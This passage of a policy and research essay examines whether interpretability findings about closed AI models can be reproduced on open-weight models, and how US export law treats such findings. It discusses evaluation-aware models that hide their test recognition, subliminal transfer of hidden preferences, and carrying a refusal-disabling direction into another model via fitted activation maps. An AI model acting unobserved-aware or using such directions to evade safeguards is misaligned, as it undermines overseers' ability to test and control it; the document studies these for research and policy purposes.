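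*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also used a layer range from Claude to study another model. The researchers built a model that recognises tests without mentioning them, then checked whether the J-lens could detect this. They took a list of evaluation-related words from Gurnee and colleagues and looked only between 38% and 92% of the model's depth, where Anthropic had located the workspace. This range covered roughly layers 24 to 58 of the 63 available. They had good reason to borrow it, since choosing layers by their own results would have made the lens look better than it was. However, it ruled out only a little under half of the layers.

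This pair supports the objection more strongly than the other two, but it also shows how much the reproduction depended on publication. Nanda had the method, the findings and the advice on implementation, and Anthropic released code and a demonstration on open-weight models. If the company had published only the formula for the J-lens, other researchers could still have applied it to Qwen and would probably have noticed the unspoken words quickly. They might have taken much longer to think of swapping one concept for another across several questions.

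### Introspection, a partial failure

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether Claude can notice changes to its own activations. He added the direction for a concept to the activations while asking Claude whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Claude sometimes reported that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials with no injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to notice one. Within months, at least five groups took up the question. They cite Lindsey but not one another, so their results are fairly independent.

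The results are mixed. *Latent Introspection* (February 2026) reproduced the core finding in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, but only in the model's internal signals. In its written answers, the model denied that anything had been injected, while its middle layers showed signs of detection that faded in later layers. Telling the model how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with an increase of only 0.6% in false positives. The internal signals carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, roughly half of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification. Less extensive checks on two larger models also found signals.

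Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ran the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B for *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). These models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably name the concept. The results also depended heavily on how the question was phrased. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, describes a stricter test of the same Llama model that counted only cases meeting Lindsey's full definition. The test found no such case at any of the many injection strengths tried, several of them at different layers. The two results are compatible if Llama can detect that something is wrong but cannot name the concept.

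Even the models' apparent ability to detect injections may be partly an illusion. *Introspection or entropy* repeated the experiment on 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts, and traced the change in the models' answers to how confident they were of "yes" or "no" beforehand. On this account, almost any disturbance will make a model that is nearly certain of "no" say "yes" more often, whether or not the model has noticed the disturbance. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model detected injections more often than expected by chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer.

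Claude may have an ability that the open models lack, or Lindsey's result may share a flaw that the later controls exposed. Nobody outside Anthropic can determine which, because the obvious test, running those controls on Claude, requires write access to its activations. A successful reproduction on an open model supports a claim about a closed one much more than a failed reproduction undermines it, because the company can always reply that its model is different.

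### Timing and independence

The table shows the order in which the results appeared. A work counts as drawing on the closed-model study if its researchers used that study's method or set out to test its claims.

| Closed-model finding | Open-weight study | Interval | Drew on the closed-model study? | How well it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona features, GPT-4o, June 2025 | Soligo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | Slightly earlier | No | A direction controls misbehaviour, with less detail about its content |
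| The same | Vetter and colleagues, four models | 14 months later | Yes | Similar features, which work in both directions |
| Evaluation awareness, Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | Almost three months earlier | No | A readable signal, but no answer about Claude's behaviour |
| J-space, Claude, July 2026 | Nanda's team, Qwen 3.6 27B | Published together | Yes, from a draft | Core claims held, but tests on rhyme, arithmetic and multi-step recall failed |
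| Introspection, Claude, October 2025 | *Latent Introspection*, Qwen 32B | Four months later | Yes | Detection partly, naming unreliable |

These published cases probably make reproduction look easier than it is, because researchers who try a method on an open model and get nothing often don't publish. Nobody can set out to reproduce a finding that a company has never disclosed.

With that reservation, the objection is largely right about general findings. In two of the four cases, outsiders had the main idea before the company published it. But the objection is wrong about findings that concern one model. Work on Qwen or Llama could not have shown, for example, whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

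### Findings that appear only in the strongest models

The open-weight studies looked for phenomena that were already present in models of modest ability. Future mechanisms may appear only in the most capable models, in which case outsiders would have to wait for an open-weight model that has them.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of about four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

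"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

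Developers also don't publish every finding on the day they release a model, and the delay uses up some of the wait. Let L be the time until an open-weight model becomes as capable as the closed one, P the time until the developer publishes its finding, and R the time that outsiders then need for the research. After publication, the finding stays out of their reach for about

max(0, L − P) + R.

Anthropic published the J-space paper nine months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, one of the models the paper studied. In Epoch AI's data, Sonnet 4.5 scores 147.2, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026, four months after Sonnet's release. The lag before an open model caught up (L) was therefore about four months and the delay before publication (P) was nine, so outsiders already had a comparable open model when the paper appeared. The same was true of OpenAI's persona paper,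 which appeared about six months after the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 had overtaken GPT-4o. Findings in a system card come out with the model, so P is zero and outsiders face the full lag.

A company that never publishes gains more than L, because outsiders must also think of the question. It is impossible to say how much more from these cases, because they all involve published work.

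Estimates of L vary a good deal. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and leading companies have not released some of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that the services used to run open models may make them look worse than they are.

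In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured open-weight models' lag behind closed ones in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older. On long simulated attacks, it matched one almost seven months older. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3, in October 2026.

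More recent estimates of the gap differ. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter American rules on renting out chips, and better defences against copying a model by training on its answers, could widen the gap for Chinese models to nine months. A few weeks later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. If the leading companies have just made a large advance, the lag in days can be short even when the difference in ability is large.

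None of these numbers measures how long an internal mechanism takes to appear in open models. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its cyber results about any other capability, and inferring a mechanism from a benchmark score is even harder to justify. Two models can score the same while only one can detect when someone has altered its activations. AISI also says that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If an unusual mechanism caused such a jump, the four-month estimate may be far too short.

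The wait also depends on who is doing the research. Most of the studies above used models with between 3 and 70 billion weights, because those are affordable to study, but the open models closest to the frontier are much bigger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier in a year or less, which may be a better guide for a university group than four months. The wait is probably shorter for China's leading laboratories than for anyone else outside the American companies, because they make many of the strongest open-weight models and can study a new one before they release it.

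## How far one model's internals reveal another's

Someone who studies Qwen learns about Claude only as far as the two models work alike. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that different networks generally learn similar features and connect them into similar circuits, even when their training differs. A result reproduced on Qwen would be evidence about Qwen alone if the hypothesis were false. If it held completely, a finding about an open-weight model would describe every comparable closed one, and withholding findings about the closed models would protect little except where their features are located.

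*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "universal". Two networks may produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, carry the same information in their activations, or have matching parts that do the same job. Models A and B in the French example carry the same information in different parts. A study can therefore provide evidence for universality in one sense and against it in another.

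### Matching neurons one by one

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching parts, under conditions that favoured finding them. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and compared their neurons, which are the single units of the feed-forward blocks. For neuron i in one copy and neuron j in another, they calculated the correlation over 100 million tokens:

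ρᵢⱼ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ).

Here v is a neuron's activity on a token, μ is its average and σ its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means the two neurons rise and fall together on the same text. With so many neurons to choose from, some will match by luck. So for each neuron the researchers took its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, subtracted the highest correlation after randomly rotating that copy's neurons, and averaged the difference over the other four copies.

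Only 1,253 of the first copy's 98,304 neurons (a little over 1%) scored above 0.5, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the cut-off is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed it usually had a clear function. Some responded to a particular letter or to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth.

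Models from two companies probably share even fewer neurons. But *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that the shared neurons appear early in training and mostly stay shared. Switching them off changed the models' predictions, while switching off all the others made little difference. If that holds in larger models, the small fraction of neurons that networks share has a disproportionate effect on their predictions.

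A low count of matching neurons is also weaker evidence against universality than it seems, because a network can spread a concept across many neurons, and two networks can spread the same concept differently.

### Comparing distances instead

One way around this is to ignore the coordinates and compare only how similar pairs of inputs are within each model. In the French example, the inner product of the average French text and the average other text is 3×1 + 1×1 = 4 in model A and 1×1 + 3×1 = 4 in model B. The averages also have the same lengths in both models, √10 and √2. The two models are therefore identical by this test, even though a French direction from one is useless in the other.

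Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used a measure of this kind. For each input i, they listed the k inputs that model 1 represents as most similar to it, N₁(i), and did the same for model 2. Their score is the average overlap between the two lists:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

If k is 10 and the lists have three inputs in common on average, m is 0.3.

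Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar. They conclude that networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. Among other reasons, they argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, and that a bigger network is more likely to be able to express the best one.

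Whether capable models grow more alike matters directly to the proposal to share methods and withhold findings. If they do, the strongest open-weight models will become better stand-ins for closed ones, and findings about one model will apply more to others.

The evidence for the trend has since weakened. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as showing that the apparent alignment may partly reflect chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour score. Models may well agree about which texts are close to each other, but it is much less certain that they agree more as they improve, and policy should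 not depend on it.

### Two autoencoders for one model

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from different language models, paired features that were active on the same tokens, and found that the models arranged their features similarly. It also measured how the similarity varied across groups of related concepts, such as emotions.

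But an autoencoder's features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both picked out the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

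Paulo and Belrose compared the features that separate autoencoders learned from the same model. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them when trained on Pythia-160M, while those with 131,000 shared only 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases.

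Earlier studies had found that autoencoders for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features, but those autoencoders were smaller and used an older design. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between autoencoders of the older design. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, so a second training run might have produced a noticeably different set.

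Some of the evidence for universality may be weaker than it appears. One study successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using Google's published autoencoders. Google's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started all of these autoencoders from the same random seed, which probably made the features easier to match.

The two autoencoders described exactly the same weights, so the disagreement behind the 30% figure comes from the tool and doesn't show that Llama and Claude differ. It also doesn't affect a direction computed as a difference in means, which involves no random seed. But failing to find a feature is only weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. If a team reproduces Anthropic's work on Qwen and doesn't find some feature, Qwen may lack the concept, or the autoencoder may have missed it because of its random seed.

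### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Suppose that two models do represent the same concepts but on different axes. A researcher can then try to estimate the map between them. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, which gives pairs of activations (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on, and looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖².

In the French example, the two averages make two pairs. The French average gives W(3, 1) = (1, 3), and the average for other text gives W(1, 1) = (1, 1). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives W(2, 0) = (0, 2), so W sends the first axis to the second. It must then send the second axis to the first, because (1, 1) has to stay where it is:

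W = [0 1; 1 0].

This matrix swaps the two numbers in any activation, and the error is zero. It turns model A's French direction, (2, 0), into model B's, (0, 2), so steering model B with the mapped direction now works. To use model A's probe on model B, the researcher applies the inverse map to model B's activations and then runs the probe on the result.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this with real models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted maps, with a constant offset added, between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. As a first test, they ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the result and ran it through the later layers of the other. The prediction error was 11% higher than the larger model's own when they went from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, and 39% higher when they went from the 2-billion-weight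 Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-weight one. From the larger Gemma to the smaller, it was only 8% higher.

A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on activations mapped from Pythia-160M as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering directions transferred less reliably than probes. When Chen and colleagues moved directions for European languages from the small Gemma to the large one, some worked nearly as well as the large model's own and others hardly worked at all, with few in between. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also found that steering directions can still work when mapped this way from a small model to a large one.

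These results support universality in the sense of shared information, at least within a model family. They provide less evidence about Qwen and Claude, which different companies trained on different data.

These maps also do little for someone without access to model B. Fitting W requires paired activations from both models, so it needs read access to model B, and steering needs write access as well. Somebody with read access could find the French direction without a map, by running French and English texts through model B and taking the difference in means. The map saves very little work for a single direction, but it can save a lot for an autoencoder. Chen and colleagues mapped an autoencoder from the smaller Pythia model to the larger, where it worked poorly at first. Using it as a starting point for further training cut the computing needed by 30 to 50%.

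Letting a partner record activations can still be risky, even on harmless text, because the partner can use them to fit these maps. Each row of W has as many unknowns as model A has dimensions, so if model A has 5,000 dimensions, fitting W takes at least 5,000 pairs of activations. Every token can supply a pair, so the minimum is only about ten pages of text. The text doesn't have to mention the concept the partner is interested in. A partner could fit W on ordinary documents, then use it to carry a direction for nerve agents from an open-weight model into the developer's model. The map would probably be poor for chemistry if the documents were all weather reports, but a broader sample would work better.

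### Translation without paired texts

Even the pairs may be unnecessary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar texts. It considers an attacker who has stolen a database of these vectors but has neither the texts nor access to the model that made the vectors. The attacker can, however, freely run a different embedding model.

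The French example shows why this might be possible. Someone who receives the unlabelled points (1, 3) and (1, 1) from model B can calculate that their lengths are √10 and √2. The French average in model A also has length √10, so (1, 3) is presumably French. Jha and colleagues trained a network to use the same sort of regularity among a million vectors from each model. Its translations had to be indistinguishable from real vectors to a second network, return to their starting point when translated back, and preserve the distances between texts.

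For many pairs of models built on different designs, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of about 8,000 others more than 90% of the time. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, the figure ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Translating into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, succeeded at best 35% of the time. Given the translated vectors of 50 company emails, an existing inversion tool recovered some real information from up to 80% of the emails.

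Jha and colleagues take this as evidence for a strong version of the hypothesis from Huh and colleagues. The models were small, with 110 to 278 million weights in the main experiments, and the vectors were final outputs. Whether the method would work on activations from the middle of a chatbot is an open question. The attacker also needs many vectors. For one pair of models, accuracy fell only from 92% to 81% when the number of vectors from the unknown model was cut to 50,000, but it fell to 1% with 10,000.

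Ordinary users of Claude receive no vectors, so they can't use any of these techniques. Outsiders can study an open-weight model to learn what to look for in a closed one and roughly how deep to look, but they normally need the closed model's activations to get a direction's coordinates in that model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Users of a proprietary model can train another model on the text they receive from it. This is called distillation, and the original model is the teacher and the new one the student. *KDFP* (2026) notes that when the teacher is proprietary, the student can learn only from its inputs and outputs. If the student acquired the teacher's internals as well as its answers, an outsider could study those internals by distilling the proprietary model and examining the student.

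There is a theorem that seems to promise this. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, start from an established result about models that, like language models, turn a final activation into probabilities. If two such models of equal width give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and use all the dimensions they have, then their last-layer activations are related by

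f(x) = A f′(x),

where A is some invertible matrix. Any concept that a simple probe can read from the last layer of one is then readable from the other.

Even this ideal student would not be enough to recover the teacher's coordinates, because the outputs are the same for any invertible matrix A. A direction v′ in the student corresponds to Av′ in the teacher, and finding A requires the teacher's activations. The theorem also does not cover the middle layers, where most of the findings in earlier sections came from.

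Real students only come close to their teachers, and then the guarantee can fail badly. The standard training objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p(y) is the teacher's probability for token y and q(y) the student's. Each disagreement counts in proportion to p(y). If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student one in a billion, that token adds only about 0.000007 to the total. The underlying scores, called logits, differ by about 6.9, which can reflect a large difference in the activations.

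Nielsen and colleagues prove that the squared difference between two models' logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times their divergence, where τ is the lowest probability either model assigns to any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/100,000, so the factor is at least 53 million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Their experiments agree with the theory. On a small artificial dataset, students trained in the standard way matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the correlation between their last-layer activations and the teacher's was only 0.58. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the correlation was 0.999. The researchers also trained teachers on pictures of birds, whose activations let a probe read attributes such as crest colour. The standard students still identified the species well, but probes on them were barely better than guessing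 among the 33 attributes. Probes on students trained to match logits were far better, though not as good as those on the teacher.

These experiments used small image classifiers and toy data, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. The direction of the result probably does, because training on a teacher's text minimises the same divergence on average. A company that sells only its model's text output reveals less about the model's internals than one that also returns the full list of probabilities, from which a customer could work out the logits.

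*Circuit Distillation* (2025) starts from the same limitation, that a student trained only on outputs has to find its own way of doing the task. To make the student adopt the teacher's way, the paper adds a term to the training objective that aligns components of the student with matching circuits in the teacher. This worked better than training on outputs alone, but it requires the teacher's internals, which the outsider was trying to obtain.

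### Hidden preferences

Research on what Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning seems to contradict this. In 2025 they told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as the cat, and had it write only sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers, it often began to name that animal as its favourite.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces subliminal learning to the models' activations. Instructing the teacher model to love cats shifts its activations in a direction that can be computed as a difference in means, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs learns a direction with the same effect. The student inherits something internal from outputs that never mention cats, but this happens mainly when both models start from the same weights.

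Subliminal learning may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it occurred when they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which save computation by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model that had learned to prefer wolves named them in about half of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it named them in about 13% of its answers, not far above the 9% for an untouched model.

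Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on both points in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M and found traces of it between models that had nothing obvious in common. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and how much the animal's probability typically rose in those cases.

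| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect between unrelated models is real but usually tiny, although one student gained 61 points despite different starting weights and text order. It is also unclear whether anything internal passed from teacher to student. In the Pythia models, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's still produced 40 to 92% of the same-model effect. A student can pick up a bias from these frequencies without representing it the way the teacher does.

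This transfer is of little use to an outsider trying to look inside a closed model, because it is strong when the student starts from the teacher's weights, which the outsider does not have. Cloud's group produced it reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but the student stays on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders cannot read its activations either.

Closed models that began as open ones are an exception. A company may download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on private data and sell access to the result without releasing the new weights. Outsiders can then study the original model, which has the same width and much the same axes as the closed one. The work on emergent misalignment showed that, within one family of fine-tuned Qwen models, a direction from one version controlled misbehaviour in others without any map between them. A direction found in the open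 model is likely to work less well the more the company has retrained its version, but anyone who got write access to the closed model could try it at once.

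## What export law already allows and restricts

Export law is the obvious tool for a government that wants to keep a closed model's weights and activations from a rival. American export law already covers much of what laboratories tell foreigners. How it treats information depends mostly on whether the information is public or soon will be, and it does not distinguish methods from findings.

### What counts as technology

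The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of most commercial goods, software and technical knowledge from the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The EAR define technology as information "necessary for" developing, producing, using or repairing an item, among other activities. The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration reproduces this definition in *Technology Definitions*, with notes stating that technology can take any form, including formulas, tables and conversation, and that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. Information that does not meet the definition of technology falls outside the rules, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

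The definition of technology may cover a direction that switches off a model's refusals, because that direction is arguably necessary for producing the altered model, which would be a new item. It probably doesn't cover the observation that features linked to panic were active while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote down a wrong answer, because that observation isn't necessary for building or running anything.

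Whether an exporter needs a licence for an item covered by the EAR depends mostly on the Commerce Control List, which gives sensitive items code numbers. Covered items that are not on the list are designated EAR99, and Americans can usually send them to China without a licence. They do need one if the item is for a forbidden use, such as work for a military intelligence service, or if the recipient is on the Entity List, which names organisations that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. BIS added Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, to the Entity List in January 2025.

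Under the rule on "deemed exports", telling a foreign national something in the United States, or letting them read it on a screen, counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa sees a controlled design at an American laboratory, the laboratory has exported the design to China. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

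### Published information

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a website, in a library or at an open conference. The exclusion also covers a manuscript intended for publication when the writer sends it to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research. An American could therefore send a draft paper on sparse autoencoders to a co-author in Shanghai before publishing it.

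BIS has applied this principle even to sensitive subjects. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older set of BIS questions and answers, describes a scientist who wants to publish in a foreign journal and whose research is in an area that requires a licence for every country except Canada. BIS answers that the scientist does not need a licence to publish, wherever they work. The answer would change if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

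The exclusion covers only what the publisher released. Publishing labels for Claude 3 Sonnet's features, as Anthropic did, does not also publish the directions behind them. A file that people can download only after promising not to share it may not qualify either, because the promise restricts further dissemination.

The EAR still covers two kinds of published material, and both exceptions depend on how easily someone could use the material. One is certain encryption software. A printed book of encryption source code is exempt, but the same code on a disk is not automatically exempt. The other is files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool could use directly to make a gun frame. A similar exception for AI could cover a steering vector or trained autoencoder, which a program can load, but not the paper describing it. This would separate artefacts from written knowledge, so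 many findings would be treated the same way as methods.

### Directive 189 and fundamental research

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

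The policy behind this exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. American officials feared that the Soviet Union was obtaining military technology through scientific contacts, although a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson had concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the leakage. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control over federally funded research, the government should classify it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is federally funded, still cites the directive in its guidance on the exclusion.

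Reagan's directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. It does not treat a general procedure differently from a fact about one object. Its classification provision applies to federally funded work, but section 734.8 applies regardless of who funds the research, so a company's research can qualify too. The government would have difficulty classifying a company's own discoveries because, with narrow exceptions, it can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

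Under a BIS note to section 734.8, results lose the fundamental research exclusion and become subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep them restricted or proprietary, if they otherwise fall within the regulations' scope. The exclusion also does not cover technology that someone supplies so that others can do fundamental research. If Anthropic gave a university controlled design information to help it study Claude, the university's publishable results could be exempt, but the information Anthropic supplied would not be.

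### The control on closed weights

For a time, American rules did single out the internals of closed models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides restricting chips, it created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and left open-weight models alone. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would use

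6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about a third of the threshold. The rule also covered weights that someone produced abroad with controlled American chips, including versions that others had fine-tuned or compressed.

As worded, the entry would probably not have covered a sparse autoencoder made from a controlled model, because the autoencoder is a separate network that takes far less computing power to train. Training one with 34 million features on ten billion activation vectors from a model of width 10,000 would take about 4 × 10²² operations by the earlier formula, 12dFT. The control therefore protected what an outsider would need to make new findings, but not the findings themselves.

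The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to meet most of its requirements, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). But the announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and after GAO issued a decision on the matter, another law firm, Pillsbury, warned clients that the rule was still legally in effect. The provision on foreign-made weights was still in the official text in August 2026.

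BIS repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that nobody ever enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the provisions removed, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the provision on foreign-made weights was also removed. The weights of an American closed model are therefore presumably EAR99 unless another entry on the control list applies, though BIS has not announced this. If so, export law restricts China's access to chips much more tightly than its access to weights, and companies keep their weights from ordinary Chinese firms mainly by choice.

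### After the distillation accusations

In September 2026, American officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions and Entity List designations in July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any companies on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy against it. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times in November, notes that distillation is not illegal. Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

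The November rule followed these accusations but targets computing power. A licence is now necessary to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

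Interpretability often needs far less: Neel Nanda's team made its rough J-lens for a very large Qwen model on eight chips.

The rule could still delay the open-weight models that outsiders use to reproduce findings from closed ones. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the American government's term for AI.) Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and much depends on how BIS handles their applications, which it says it will decide case by case.

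### Four results under the American rules

BIS's rules include no examples from interpretability. The table applies the wording in place since 19 November 2026, and BIS could disagree if a company asked for an opinion.

| Result | Do the EAR cover it? | Licence needed to share it with China? |
|---|---|---|
| Published method, such as the formula for the J-lens | No | No |
| Unpublished method, such as a company's secret recipe for training autoencoders | Probably, unless it comes from fundamental research intended for publication | Usually not, but yes for a recipient on the Entity List or a forbidden use |
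| Published finding about a closed model, such as the error rates of Gemini's probes | No | No |
| Unpublished finding about a closed model, such as a direction for refusal | Only if it counts as technology and the company means to keep it | The same as for an unpublished method |

Whether export law restricts a method or a finding depends partly on whether it has been published. The distinction between methods and findings matters only indirectly, because an unpublished method is more likely than an unpublished finding to be necessary for making something. If anything, the law is therefore stricter about unpublished methods, whereas the proposal is to share methods and withhold findings.

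A company might need a licence to describe its model's refusal direction to one engineer at Zhipu. But on the wording of section 734.7, it could put the full list of coordinates on its website without a licence, and the engineer could read them there. Export law therefore can't stop a developer from publishing its findings. It also doesn't stop an American company from sharing most unpublished findings privately with a Chinese one.

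### Agreeing to withhold findings

An agreement between rival states could make the American rules harder to satisfy. Suppose scientists from both countries work together in an American laboratory and promise, for national security reasons, to publish their methods but not their findings about particular models. That promise is the kind of restriction that the definition of fundamental research rules out. One could argue that the whole project then loses the fundamental research exclusion, even for methods that the scientists discuss before publishing them.

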